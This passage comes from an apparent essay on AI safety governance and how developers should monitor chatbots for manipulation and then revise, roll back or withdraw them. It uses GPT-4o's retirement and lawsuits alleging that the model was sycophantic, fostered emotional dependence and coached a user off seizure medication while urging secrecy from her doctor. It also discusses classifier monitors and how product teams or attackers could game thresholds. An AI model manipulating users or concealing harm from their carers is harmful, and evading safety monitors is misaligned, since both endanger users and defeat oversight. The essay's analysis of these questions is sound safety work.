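OpenAI retired GPT-4o in stages. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, organisations with custom chatbots built on the model could keep using it until April, and old conversations continued with newer models.

| Date | Who loses GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | ChatGPT users (paying users regained it within days) |
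| 13 February 2026 | ChatGPT users, except in some organisations' custom chatbots |
| 17 February 2026 | API customers using "chatgpt-4o-latest", the version from ChatGPT |
| 3 April 2026 | Business, enterprise and education customers with custom chatbots |
| 14 January 2027 (planned) | API customers pinned to the versions of August and November 2024 |

OpenAI announced the January 2027 shutdown three months ahead, half its stated minimum notice for generally available models, and did not explain the shorter notice. Wu adds that OpenAI never offered a dated copy of any GPT-4o version later than November 2024. Outside researchers therefore have no ordinary way to test the version that people used during GPT-4o's last months in ChatGPT, and some of those users later sued over that version.

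### What the lawsuits allege

Seven lawsuits filed in California on 6 November 2025 concerned six adults and a boy, four of whom had died by suicide. The Japanese incident log 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう, citing the Associated Press, reports their central claim that OpenAI released GPT-4o early despite internal warnings that it was excessively sycophantic and psychologically manipulative. Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over claims ChatGPT advised Amazon engineer* reports that other families allege the model formed emotional bonds with users, sometimes to the detriment of their relationships with friends and relatives.

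A later lawsuit bears directly on the choice of action. Black Enterprise's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication* (2026) reports that the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer with epilepsy, sued on 27 October 2026. They allege that GPT-4o drew up a schedule that cut her seizure medicine from 400 milligrams a day to nothing in about 25 days. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* adds that the model allegedly told her not to mention this to her doctor and praised her for refusing a blood test that could have revealed it. She reportedly died on 12 February 2026, the day before OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. The allegations are unproven. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it had since discontinued the model.

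Openly offering a dangerous schedule would be bad advice but not necessarily manipulation. The alleged encouragement to hide it from her doctors is closer to manipulation, because it would have exploited her already stated distrust of them. If the account is accurate, the September router did not keep these conversations away from GPT-4o, and the plan was already under way when OpenAI announced the model's retirement.

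Her family proposes a filter, arguing that OpenAI should have made prescription advice off-limits, just as its rules forbid the model to reproduce copyrighted text no matter what the user says. Such a filter could have been in place long before the retirement. But it would also deny answers to many people, since OpenAI says that more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness. Blocking only plans to stop a prescribed medicine without a doctor would affect far fewer of them than blocking every question about drugs.

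Withdrawing one model also leaves faults elsewhere in the product unfixed. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports a suit over a suicide in April 2026, two months after GPT-4o left ChatGPT. The parents allege that ChatGPT reinforced harmful ideas about death and never alerted them, even though their son had asked it directly about ending his life. If they are right, better alerts and age restrictions would matter more than the choice of model.

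### Autonomy or dependence?

Many of the people a withdrawal would protect may oppose it. Users' objections to the removal and retirement of GPT-4o are imperfect evidence of this, because OpenAI never called either step protective. The router is a closer match because it dealt specifically with sensitive conversations, and users objected to it too. About 8 per cent of the 57,419 interpretable posts that Wu collected under the hashtag #keep4o were mainly about routing, safety mechanisms and similar interventions.

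On one reading, the protesters were adults defending a tool they had chosen. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English posts from the first nine days. About 13 per cent described depending on GPT-4o for work or other practical tasks, including one from a creative professional who said that losing it without notice was a huge blow to business. Of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 28 per cent also mentioned users' rights, compared with 15 per cent of other posts, but they were not significantly more likely to mention grief or betrayal. Lai concludes that the way a company makes a change can matter as much as the result. Among the posts in Wu's collection that gave a reason for keeping the model, 29 per cent appealed to users' rights and 28 per cent said there was no equivalent.

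The protest can also be read as a symptom of the harm. In Lai's sample, twice as many posts expressed emotional attachment as practical dependence, and some described GPT-4o as a dead friend. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. Wu also quotes a post by an OpenAI staff member known as roon, who called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model" and hoped it would die soon. If users love a model because it exploited their loneliness, their love cannot show that the model is harmless.

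Neither study shows which reading is correct. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270, with an average of almost ten posts each, so a small, committed group wrote most of the posts they measured. Someone who says GPT-4o got them through a depression may be describing real help, dependence or both. A developer could learn more by withdrawing a model from randomly chosen groups on different dates and asking a few months later how people were sleeping, working and getting on with their friends.

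Protest does show the harm that withdrawal can cause. If attachment raised the harm of removing the model from 15 to 40 units in the earlier illustration, the threshold for preferring removal to a patch would rise from 24 to 69 per cent. Some of that harm could fall on the users themselves. Casey Fiesler, a professor whom Willison cites, pointed out that people who rely on a model for advice about their lives could suffer if it disappeared without warning.

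A developer can reduce the harm to users by choosing carefully how it withdraws the model. Lai suggests archives, optional access to the old model and ways to carry parts of a relationship over to a new one. Archives are safe enough in most cases. Optional access is much riskier once a developer has confirmed manipulation, because the people who choose to stay are likely to be the most attached. OpenAI's compromise of August 2025 cut the number of people who used GPT-4o but kept it available to those who wanted it most. A longer notice period gives users more time to prepare but also exposes them to the model for longer. If safety is the reason for withdrawal, the developer should keep the notice short, say plainly why it is withdrawing the model, and apply its strictest filter and routing until the last day.

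## When must the safety case be revised, and not only the model?

A developer may need to roll back a model without revising its safety case (the argument that the model is safe), or vice versa. Suppose a safety case allows for one manipulative update a year, provided that staff remove it within two days. If staff roll back the year's first such update in a day and a half, the safety case needs no revision. Now suppose staff discover that their classifier catches 40 per cent of manipulative conversations, when the safety case assumes 80. The developer must then revise the safety case, even if the model is behaving well and doesn't need to be rolled back.

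A change in how people use the model can also take it outside the scope of its safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches a case in which the developer allows for a year of expected improvement in users' prompts and tools, and has to write a new case once that allowance is used up. For manipulation, the relevant limits concern users, so a homework helper leaves the scope of its safety case if teenagers start to confide in it every night, even if the model hasn't changed since release.

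### Defeaters and safety performance indicators

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three types of defeater, or reason to doubt a safety case, illustrated here with invented findings about a chatbot:

- A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that a claim is false. For example, an audit finds more manipulation than the claim allows.
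- An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence. For example, the people who labelled the test conversations disagreed about what counts as manipulation.
- An undercutting defeater is a flaw in the step from evidence to claim. For example, the test conversations had five exchanges, but many users talk for fifty.

Bad labels or short test conversations don't show that the model manipulates anyone. They remove the developer's grounds for believing that it doesn't.

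*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies Assurance 2.0, a strict method under which the developer must investigate each defeater until it is either refuted or sustained. Until then, the affected claim counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it, up to the claim that the system is safe.

Defeaters can come from any source, including a lawsuit or a tester's hunch. Developers can monitor continuously for one particular defeater with a safety performance indicator, which links a measurement and a threshold to a claim. The term comes from UL 4600, a safety standard for self-driving cars and other autonomous products. The blog post *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) explains that if the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false and the developer should update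 the argument.

Denney and Pai, who work on aviation safety at NASA's Ames Research Center, add the exposure in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024). Exposure is the amount of use over which staff count events. For example, one of their indicators allows at most one aircraft to run off the side of a runway in a million taxi operations.

A claim can fail even while every indicator stays within its threshold, as Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*. They propose further monitors to check whether the indicators themselves are working, and several of these would suit a chatbot. One detects harm that occurred without any earlier warning from the indicators. Others detect new violations that arrive before staff have analysed the last ones, violations whose cause nobody can find, and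 violations that recur after the developer has responded.

Denney and Pai are mainly concerned with "practical drift", in which operators gradually relax safety measures to improve performance, and nothing bad happens to warn them. Their example, with illustrative numbers, is an aircraft that taxis itself using a camera and a neural network. A backup should disengage the network when it loses track of the runway's centre line, but the backup failed 8 of 32 tests before deployment. To get more aircraft through the runway, operators then let the aircraft stray further before the backup acts, and the backup fails on 4 of 10 occasions. The estimated chance of running off the runway rises by about half, too little to change its official risk category. After the operators also delay the emergency brake, the chance is 15 times the original and above the approved limit, although no aircraft has left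 the runway.

A chatbot company could drift in the same way. It might loosen a filter because users find the replies stiff, extend the deadline for reviewing flagged conversations from 12 hours to 24 over a holiday, and start releasing updates to 20 per cent of users at first instead of 5. Each change might look minor, but together they would leave the safety case describing precautions that the company no longer takes. Denney and Pai advise keeping the original measurement even after operators relax the safeguard. If the company narrowed its definition of manipulation when it loosened the filter, the drift would not show in its figures.

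### Which claim does a signal undermine?

Each of the four claims in the simple safety case for a chat assistant is vulnerable to different findings.

| Finding | Claim it undermines | What staff should check first |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers confirm more manipulation in random traffic | The model rarely manipulates | Whether chance or reviewers' mistakes could explain the rise |
| Manipulative replies get past the filter | Safeguards stop most of what remains | How many new examples the filter catches |
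| A serious incident emerges that no classifier flagged | Monitoring would detect a rise | Whether the classifier misses similar conversations |
| A rollback takes longer than planned | The response would limit the harm | Which step caused the delay |

An incident that the classifier missed can matter even if it did little harm. Suppose a woman reports that the assistant spent three weeks trying to turn her against her sister, but she recognised the manipulation and ignored the advice. The classifier flagged none of these conversations. If it can't detect this kind of manipulation, it would also miss many similar cases, including some in which people did cut off their families.

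On the other hand, a classifier that catches four cases in five misses one in five, and the safety case may already allow for that. The blog post on UL 4600 makes the same point about cars. If a safety case allows for one incident of a given type in every 100 million kilometres, a single incident does not invalidate it, and engineers have to look at the whole fleet's record. For the chatbot, staff could write 50 variations on the woman's conversations and plant them in the traffic. If the classifier flags about 40, it probably missed the original by bad luck. If it flags three, the monitoring claim has failed for this kind of manipulation.

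The bad update reached users because it passed the tests before release, and the version restored by a rollback probably passed the same tests. AISI notes that a search that finds no problems is good evidence only if there are positive reasons to trust the search. Once a manipulative model has passed, the developer has less reason to trust the tests, which weakens the safety case for every version that relied on them.

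Invented figures show how large the effect can be. Suppose one version in ten is manipulative, and the developer believes that its tests pass 5 per cent of manipulative versions and 95 per cent of sound ones. A version that passes then has a 0.6 per cent chance of being manipulative. After the bad update, engineers work out that the tests actually pass half of all manipulative versions. Any version that passed now has a 5.5 per cent chance of being manipulative, about nine times the earlier figure, although none of the versions has changed.

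The older version has been in use for months, unlike the new one. That record is reassuring only if the monitoring would have revealed a problem during those months. The version that OpenAI restored in April 2025 also had a record of use, and it was sycophantic too.

### Testing the first claim with an audit

When chance affects the count, a crossed threshold does not prove that the claim is false, although UL 4600 treats it as proof. In the taxiing example, Denney and Pai set a strict limit of two backup failures in ten. A backup that worked exactly as well as it had in the tests would still exceed that limit 47 per cent of the time.

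Suppose a chatbot's safety case claims that fewer than 1 conversation in 1,000 is manipulative. Reviewers read 20,000 random conversations and find 31 manipulative ones, when they would expect at most 20 if the claim were true. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, chance would produce 31 or more in about 1.3 per cent of such audits.

Whether 31 cases are enough to reject the claim depends on how much risk of wrongly rejecting it the developer accepts. Rejection takes 29 cases at an error level of 5 per cent but 32 at 1 per cent, so 31 cases are enough only at the 5 per cent level. Staff who choose the level after seeing the result can choose the answer they prefer, so the developer should write the level into the safety case beforehand.

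A lower error level also makes it easier to miss a real problem. If the true rate were 1.5 in 1,000, which is 50 per cent above the claimed limit, an audit of this size would find at least 29 cases about 60 per cent of the time, but at least 32 cases only 38 per cent of the time. A larger audit would reduce both kinds of error, but reading even 20,000 conversations at two minutes each takes about 670 hours.

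Both limits put the burden of proof on whoever doubts the claim. Buhl and colleagues describe the opposite principle, that a system counts as unsafe until the developer has made a convincing argument that it is safe. Under that principle, the audit has to support the claim and not merely fail to refute it. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, reviewers could find no more than 12 cases. The developer could therefore interpret the audit as follows:

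- 12 cases or fewer support the claim.
- 13 to 28 cases leave it unsettled.
- 29 cases or more refute it at the 5 per cent level.

An audit that found exactly 20 cases would give the developer no good reason to believe the rate was below the limit, even though it would look like a pass.

Reviewers' mistakes could also change the result. If they wrongly marked one harmless conversation in every 2,000, about 10 of the 31 cases would be errors, and the remaining 21 would not refute the claim. A second team should read all 31 before the developer draws a conclusion. It should also reread some of the conversations that the first team judged harmless, because correcting only the false alarms would bias the result in the developer's favour.

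### Testing the response claim

In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, which deals with cyberattacks, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) want the developer to supply evidence that it monitors for new risks, has a procedure for revising the safety case, and would respond effectively. Barrett and colleagues work through a version with deadlines. Monitoring detects a new kind of attack within one day, staff revise the safety case within five days of detection, and the developer takes the system offline within one day of the main safety claim becoming false. The whole process takes at most seven days.

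Those deadlines allow the system to stay online while staff revise the argument, which would be a mistake if a popular chatbot were manipulating users. If a bad update adds 5,000 manipulative conversations a day, five days of revision would allow 25,000 more, so staff should contain the problem before revising the argument.

Suppose that the developer of this chatbot has claimed that no bad update will cause more than 25,000 extra manipulative conversations. The update arrives, and staff take 12 days to remove it:

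| Step | Days | Extra manipulative conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 3 | 15,000 |
| Decision | 8 | 40,000 |
| Rollback | 1 | 5,000 |
| Total | 12 | 60,000 |

The rollback restored the model to normal, but the response claim was wrong by a factor of more than two and will be just as wrong about the next update unless the developer changes its procedures or the claim. Most of the delay came from the decision, which managers would have had to make in one day to stay within 25,000. The developer could give a duty manager authority to roll back without a meeting, or it could release updates to 10 per cent of users at first, which would cut the 12-day total to 6,000. Raising the limit to 60,000 would also make the claim true, but someone with authority to accept the added risk would have to approve it.

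A plan with several steps is less likely to succeed than any one of its steps. If detection, decision and rollback each had an independent 90 per cent chance of meeting their deadlines, all three would succeed only 73 per cent of the time. Barrett and colleagues calculate that 95 per cent confidence in their small, seven-component part of a safety case requires about 99.3 per cent confidence in each component. They doubt that anyone could justify such figures for frontier AI, and add that the steps are not independent, since the same team and budget may support all of them. A developer can learn more from a timed rehearsal than from multiplying estimated probabilities.

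### How much to revise

Ratiu and colleagues separate three responses to a violated indicator: changing the safety case and its indicators, restricting operation, and changing the system. Rewriting the safety case's whole argument after every finding would be impractical, so a developer needs several degrees of revision. Four would cover most cases of manipulation.

Staff write a **note** when the safety case already allows for a finding, such as one missed conversation when the classifier is expected to miss one in five. They leave the claims unchanged. Notes can add up, so the developer should decide in advance how many of the same kind will require a closer look.

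A new evaluation is needed when the evidence for a claim in the safety case has become doubtful but nothing shows that the claim is false. It is also the minimum response after a bad update has passed the tests. Staff build a test that the bad version fails and run it on the restored version as well.

Staff **suspend a claim** when they have a credible reason to think it is false, as with 31 cases in the audit. Until they settle the matter, nobody may use that claim to justify a decision, such as releasing another update or opening the product to teenagers. If the model stays in use, containment has to make up for the missing claim. The suspension also needs an end date, after which approval lapses.

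If the main safety claim fails for a particular use and no available containment restores it, the developer must withdraw approval and end that use. For instance, it might withdraw a model from a companion app but keep it in a coding tool with a separate safety case.

These degrees are more lenient than the rule that Barrett and colleagues take from Assurance 2.0, under which one unresolved defeater leaves the whole case unsupported. If that rule were read strictly, the case for a chatbot with thousands of complaints a week would almost never be valid. But Barrett and colleagues allow developers to accept some defeaters as residual doubts. When several are open at once, they suggest ranking them by their effect on confidence, their effect on the argument's logic, how likely they are to be true and how much effort they would take to resolve.

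Google says its safety cases "may be updated" after monitoring, without specifying any such degrees. The EU's code of practice requires updates to a document it calls a Model Report.

Whatever the degree, staff need a record of what they decided and why. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) reviews 46 papers and sets out 16 requirements for documenting defeaters. Each card records, among other things, what triggered the doubt, which version it concerned, how severe it was, who raised it, and what would cause staff to reconsider it. Developers are also meant to keep cards for the defeaters they reject. If OpenAI had filled in a card when it overruled its uneasy testers in April 2025, it would have recorded its reason and what early sign from users should reopen the question. Gohar and colleagues have tried the cards in two case studies but have not yet tested whether they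 help the people who use them.

They also criticise existing continuous monitoring systems because these depend on triggers specified in advance and do not handle changes in context. The same criticism applies to decision rules. A flag-rate threshold would not detect that people had begun using a search assistant as a therapist unless someone had thought to measure that. A developer should therefore review the scope and assumptions of its safety case at fixed intervals, even when every indicator looks normal.

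### Which version does the safety case describe?

To decide when to revise the safety case, developers also need to know which version of the system it covers. According to Ratiu and colleagues, UL 4600 requires developers to link indicator data to the exact configuration that produced it. A chatbot's configuration includes the model's weights, the system prompt, the filters and any rule that routes conversations between models. A change to any of these can make earlier test results out of date.

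In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) investigated whether outsiders can follow such changes. They define a silent update as a change that materially affects how a system behaves towards users and that the provider does not publicly disclose. Their scorecard has 29 questions about version names, change logs, retirement policies, safety evaluations and similar topics. One person scored nine companies that offer their own models through an API, using public documents and ordinary API access. A co-author then checked whether the more than 270 evidence entries justified the scores. The maximum score was 37 points, or slightly less for companies to which some questions did not apply.

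| Provider | Points | Share of applicable maximum |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 23 | 62.2% |
| Cohere | 22 | 62.9% |
| Anthropic | 20 | 54.1% |
| Google | 18 | 48.6% |
| xAI | 15 | 40.5% |
| Mistral | 15 | 40.5% |
| DeepSeek | 15 | 40.5% |
| AI21 | 12 | 34.3% |
| Meta | 8 | 21.6% |

The average was 16.4 points, or 44.4 per cent. The totals matter less than the fact that all nine companies scored zero on one question. Seven publish numerical safety results, but none gives outsiders a way to verify that the model they reach through the API is the one described in the company's published safety evaluation. For example, OpenAI's report on GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-main" but does not specify which of the API's dated versions, such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", OpenAI tested. Anthropic came closest because it names a fixed version that it evaluated, but outsiders still have to take its word that they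 are using that version.

An unchanged model name can conceal changes to the model. DeepSeek's public release notes show that the model behind the name "deepseek-chat" changed across ten releases in 19 months. Eight of the nine companies keep a public change log, but only three or four (Abraham and Bucknall give both figures) describe changes in the behaviour of existing models, and only two flag changes relevant to safety. None of the seven companies that also run a chatbot discloses which dated version it uses. Six of the nine have terms of service that restrict, or could plausibly restrict, benchmarking.

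Abraham and Bucknall also scored seven companies that host other developers' models. Six met three of four transparency criteria, and the seventh, Fireworks AI, met two. One host, Replicate, identifies each version by a code computed from its contents, so a researcher can later confirm that it hasn't changed. This suggests the missing link is technically possible. Hosts can also keep a model in use after its developer retires it. Anthropic removed Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until 10 September, 143 days later.

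The study measures only what companies disclose. A developer may have complete internal records that match every conversation to a model version and a safety case. But an outside auditor who found 31 manipulative conversations in 20,000 could not show which safety case they counted against, and the developer could reply that it had since changed the model.

To replace vague legal terms such as "material change", Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers:

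- A capability trigger requires a full re-evaluation. It applies when a change moves benchmark scores beyond a set threshold, significantly alters what the model refuses to do, or introduces a new dangerous capability.
- A drift trigger requires updated documentation. It applies when the model's answers to a large fixed set of prompts shift beyond a calibrated threshold.
- A component trigger requires the provider to log and disclose the change within a fixed period. It applies to changes in such parts as the system prompt, classifiers, routing or tools.

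The proposal leaves the actual thresholds open. In April 2025, the triggers would have required OpenAI to disclose its overnight change to the system prompt. But they would probably have required too little in response to the sycophantic update. Flattery need not lower benchmark scores or change what a model refuses to do, so the update might have set off only the drift trigger, which would have required OpenAI to revise its documentation but not to test the model again. To prevent this, a regulator could add a manipulation test to those that trigger a full re-evaluation. Abraham and Bucknall warn that providers may tune their models to any fixed set of tests, and suggest changing the tests regularly or giving qualified outsiders secret ones.

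### Are safety cases just paperwork?

Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that rubber-stamp a decision. They cite the alignment researcher Greenblatt, who argues that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. A safety case about manipulation could become paper safety because an employee assigned to argue that a chatbot doesn't manipulate people has a reason to look for tests it will pass.

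Criticism of safety cases predates frontier AI. Buhl and colleagues cite engineers who think safety cases create false assurance because a good one is very hard to write and hard to review. They also acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work. Practitioners mostly consider them effective, but people who write safety cases for a living are not neutral on the question.

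Feakins and colleagues reply that Greenblatt's objection applies to a document that a company writes just before launch. Engineers who maintain a case throughout a system's life use it to gather evidence about risk, which is close to what Greenblatt wants. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) tries to counter confirmation bias by making the active search for defeaters part of the method. Barrett and colleagues recommend including people from outside the company in that search.

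This reply shows that a safety case can guide decisions, but not that a company under commercial pressure will write one that does. Indicators and a log of defeaters would at least help an auditor tell the difference. If a developer has updated its chatbot forty times in a year without recording a defeater or changing a claim, it is probably not using its safety case to make decisions.

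## Should the response be fixed in advance or left to judgement?

A developer that has written down its thresholds and actions still has to decide how binding they are. Software could restore the old model whenever a signal crosses its threshold, or managers could treat the threshold as one consideration among several.

### Reasons to fix the response

Managers have to decide on a rollback when they have the most to lose from it. Nobody depends on an update before launch, but a week later customers have built products on it, reviewers may have praised it, and withdrawing it means admitting a mistake in public. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, list harm to the AI company among the disincentives to restricting or shutting down a deployed model. Someone who writes the rule before launch works for the same company, but doesn't yet know which popular product it will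 affect.

Usage figures add to the pressure. A company has commercial reasons to fix an outage because it drives users away, but manipulation can bring users back more often. Managers may then have to weigh a firm, favourable usage figure against a rough estimate of harm. OpenAI faced a similar choice before its April 2025 launch and relied on the favourable figures.

Outsiders can also check whether a company followed a stated rule. If the rule requires a rollback within six hours of a confirmed rise in signs of manipulation, a regulator needs only the times of the report and the rollback. The regulator would have to reassess the whole decision if the company had only promised to use good judgement.

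A developer can estimate the harm caused by delay. In the earlier illustration, a positive review leaves a 61 per cent chance that the update is harmful, and rolling back at once has an expected loss of about 18 units. Suppose the 100 units of harm from a bad update build up evenly over 20 days. If managers wait for an investigation before deciding, they avoid a needless rollback of a harmless update, but users of a harmful one suffer 5 units of harm for each day of waiting. Waiting more than about two days is worse than rolling back at once, even if the investigation is certain to give the right answer. Applying the prompt patch in the meantime extends this limit to about three days.

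A company can still abandon a rule that it wrote for itself. Anthropic did this in February 2026 with its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. But when the rule is published, outsiders can at least see that the company has changed its mind.

### Objections and replies

A fixed rule covers only the signals its writers anticipated. OpenAI, for example, is unlikely to have had a threshold for the grateful emails of March 2025. In *Data monitoring committees*, a short history of the groups that oversee clinical trials, DeMets (2013) warns that the committees' charters have come to resemble legal contracts to be followed strictly, although experience shows that committees often can't do so. A developer can avoid this problem by making the rule a minimum. Staff must act when a signal crosses the threshold, but they may also act sooner, and any reviewer can start the confirmation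 step by describing something the metrics don't cover.

False alarms hurt people who rely on the model. If 15 per cent of first alarms are real, as in the earlier illustration, automatic rollback after each of 100 alarms would withdraw a harmless update 85 times. At 15 units each, that would waste 1,275 units, whereas patching after every alarm would waste 170. False alarms are therefore a much stronger objection to automatic rollback than to automatic patching.

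Staff who know the threshold may find ways to keep the metric below it. A team close to its limit could narrow the classifier's definition of manipulation, or relaunch a companion feature as a separate product with a fresh baseline. They may do this in good faith, because there is nearly always a defensible reason to adjust a classifier. Leaving the response to judgement doesn't remove the temptation, since managers rely on the same metric. The better remedy is to put people outside the product team in charge of the classifier and the baseline, and have them compare the classifier's results with reviewers' own reading of a random sample.

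A published threshold also helps attackers. Pranksters or rivals could file enough false complaints to force a rollback, and a business running a manipulative companion app on the developer's model could keep its flag rate just below the limit. A confirmation step based on random traffic would catch the false complaints, because they don't change what the model writes to other people. To deal with the companion app, the developer could publish the rule but give the exact figure only to an auditor before release. The public would then have to trust the auditor, which gives up part of the benefit of a rule that outsiders can check.

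### Clinical trials: boundaries that guide

Medicine has faced this choice for decades. According to *Protecting Clinical Trial Participants and Protecting Data Integrity*, the investigators and funders who monitored early randomised trials had no well-accepted numerical criteria for their decisions. Many trials now have a data monitoring committee of experts independent of the sponsor. The committee usually sees the results for each treatment group while the trial is running, and advises the sponsor whether to continue, change or stop it.

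Because repeated looks at the data add false alarms, trial plans set stopping boundaries, which define how strong the evidence must be to justify stopping at a given look. In *Australasian Resuscitation In Sepsis Evaluation*, a trial of emergency treatments for sepsis, the committee planned one look, after the first 500 participants. The boundary for benefit was a p-value of 0.005 at that look and 0.05 at the end. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the treatments are equally good.) Other trials set less exact boundaries. According to *The REstart or STop Antithrombotics Randomised Trial (RESTART) after stroke*, criteria for proof beyond reasonable doubt "cannot be specified precisely", and its committee uses a difference of three standard errors as a working guide.

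A committee will usually recommend stopping a trial when the results cross one of these boundaries, but it "is not obligated to do so", according to 2006 guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It may decide not to, for instance, if a drug shows a clear benefit just as new safety concerns emerge. The FDA usually considers it right to require less proof of harm than of benefit before stopping a trial. The sepsis trial had no predefined stopping rule for safety, so its committee had to use judgement.

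A chatbot developer could likewise demand less evidence to restrict a model than to release it. It could also have a committee that may recommend a temporary suspension until an uncertainty is resolved, as in the FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), a draft revision of earlier guidance. The draft also says that members should have no financial relationship with the sponsor beyond payment for their committee work. *A joint industry‐sponsored data monitoring committee model* describes four drug companies that struggled to find such members because they had long collaborated with many of the key experts. AI developers may well have the same trouble.

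The biggest obstacle to copying these committees is that manipulation has no agreed endpoint. Any two committees counting deaths in a heart drug trial should get the same number, but two teams of reviewers can read the same transcripts and disagree about which are manipulative. A precise boundary would therefore depend on an unreliable count. A developer also has no control group unless it keeps some users on the old version. And many committees meet too rarely to help with a fault that needs a response within hours. The one described in *Study Protocol for Better Evidence for Selecting Transplant Fluids (BEST-Fluids)* meets about every six months.

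A planned trial of a conversational AI coach has rules closer to those a chatbot needs. Back, Choi and Youn (2026), in *Development and validation of a voice-based conversational artificial intelligence coaching agent*, plan to test the coach with 86 elite athletes. Software will search the transcripts for signs of distress and grade them on three levels. The investigators must suspend enrolment and all sessions the same day after two alerts at the most serious level, a case at that level that the software missed, a suicide attempt, or certain other serious events. The lead investigator then has 24 hours to notify the ethics board and five working days to submit a report, and only the board can approve a restart.

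This plan fixes the immediate response and leaves the rest to judgement, but its triggers suit a small trial. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users would reach two grave alerts almost immediately, so its developer would need to use rates rather than counts for most purposes. Manipulation is also harder to define than a suicide attempt.

### Error budgets: a freeze when the allowance runs out

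Software engineers have a stricter arrangement for outages. They set a service level objective (SLO), such as answering 99.9 per cent of requests successfully, and treat the other 0.1 per cent as an error budget. A service that receives a million requests in four weeks is therefore allowed 1,000 errors. Google's *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) requires a team that exceeds its budget to halt all releases, except top-priority and security fixes, until the service meets its objective again. Google's *Implementing SLOs* warns that without such a commitment the objective becomes just another reporting metric.

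Even this policy leaves room for judgement. Thurgood lets a team continue feature work if a company-wide network fault caused the outage, and sends disputes to the chief technology officer. Google Cloud (2018) concedes that one disastrous day could freeze releases for a month. It says this may be unacceptable in practice and suggests that the team at least slow its releases drastically.

A freeze also doesn't fix the fault users already have. *Applying the Escalation Policy* (Tipton and Bramley, 2018) describes a hypothetical service whose error rate rises from 0.05 to 0.15 per cent. Engineers receive an alert after about five days, misdiagnose the problem, and release an ineffective fix on day 16. By then they have added two weeks of daily releases on top of the fault, so rollback is impractical. They halt releases on day 20, but the errors continue past day 60. A chatbot developer should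 therefore freeze releases at the first alarm, while it can still roll back, and take a separate step to protect users.

The budget itself could be applied to manipulation. Suppose a safety case allows 9,000 manipulative conversations in 30 days, and normal operation produces 6,000. An update that adds 800 a day would use up the remaining 3,000 in less than four days. Managers could then see how quickly the model is approaching the level of harm that the company said it would accept.

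But a server can record a failed request with certainty, whereas the number of manipulative conversations is an estimate. An error budget also gives every failure the same weight. Making a user feel guilty for ending a chat would count as much as deceiving someone into giving up insulin, so the most serious cases need their own trigger. And Thurgood's policy makes an exception for miscategorized errors. Engineers can usually determine the right category from the logs, but a product team could dispute the category of almost any flagged conversation.

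### Three designs in four situations

Tipton and Bramley advise engineers to "war-game" an escalation policy with invented scenarios. The table does this for three designs:

- **Automatic:** when complaints or flags cross a threshold, software restores the previous version for everyone.
- **Discretionary:** a manager sees the same figures and decides what to do, with no threshold or deadline.
- **Combined:** when complaints or flags cross a threshold, software freezes releases and applies a mild prompt patch. A named person then has 48 hours to decide on anything further.

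| Situation | Likely error: automatic | Likely error: discretionary | Likely error: combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints surge two days after a release, but flags stay flat | Needless rollback if users merely dislike the new tone | Delay, justified by flat flags and good usage figures | A patch that doesn't fit a fault nobody has identified |
| Flags jump after a classifier update | Withdrawal of a sound model | A real rise blamed on the classifier | Stiffer replies for up to two days |
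| News coverage triples complaints about an unchanged model | Return to an older version that may be worse | Dismissal of users who have only now recognised real harm | A needless patch, perhaps repeated with each new story |
| Flags rise slowly for six months with no release | Late or no alarm, then a rollback that may not address the cause | No particular day on which anyone has to act | Late or no alarm, then a patch that may not address the cause |

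When complaints rise sharply but classifier flags do not, the lack of new flags is only weak evidence that the model isn't manipulating users, because the classifier may not recognise a new form of manipulation. Automatic rollback works best in this case if the complaints are justified. Under the combined design, reviewers should read the conversations that users complained about, where they have permission, and a random sample of unflagged ones. If they read only flagged conversations, they could miss the fault that prompted the complaints.

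Judgement works well after a classifier update, because staff can run the old classifier on the same traffic and find the cause within hours. However, a team that has been right to blame the classifier several times may start blaming it without checking.

Automatic rollback makes least sense during a wave of publicity, because reports rise even though nobody has changed the model. The combined design does less damage, but it could still keep an unnecessary patch on a chatbot for months. In New Zealand, television coverage kept reports about an antidepressant high for four months. Once reviewers have examined a surge and found no change in randomly sampled traffic, the named person should be able to lift the patch and keep it off until there is new evidence.

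Any design that compares each month only with the one before will miss a slow rise. If flags grow by 3 per cent a month, they will be 19 per cent higher after six months. A running total with a fixed baseline would detect the rise, but there is no recent release to undo. The cause may be that more teenagers use the product, or that the model has stored more personal details about its users. Someone then has to decide whether the safety case still covers the way people use the product, and the combined design can only set a deadline for that decision.

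The combined design can go wrong in all four situations, but most of its errors are minor and easy to reverse. The greater danger is that managers treat the patch as the whole response.

### Overrides and lifting a restriction

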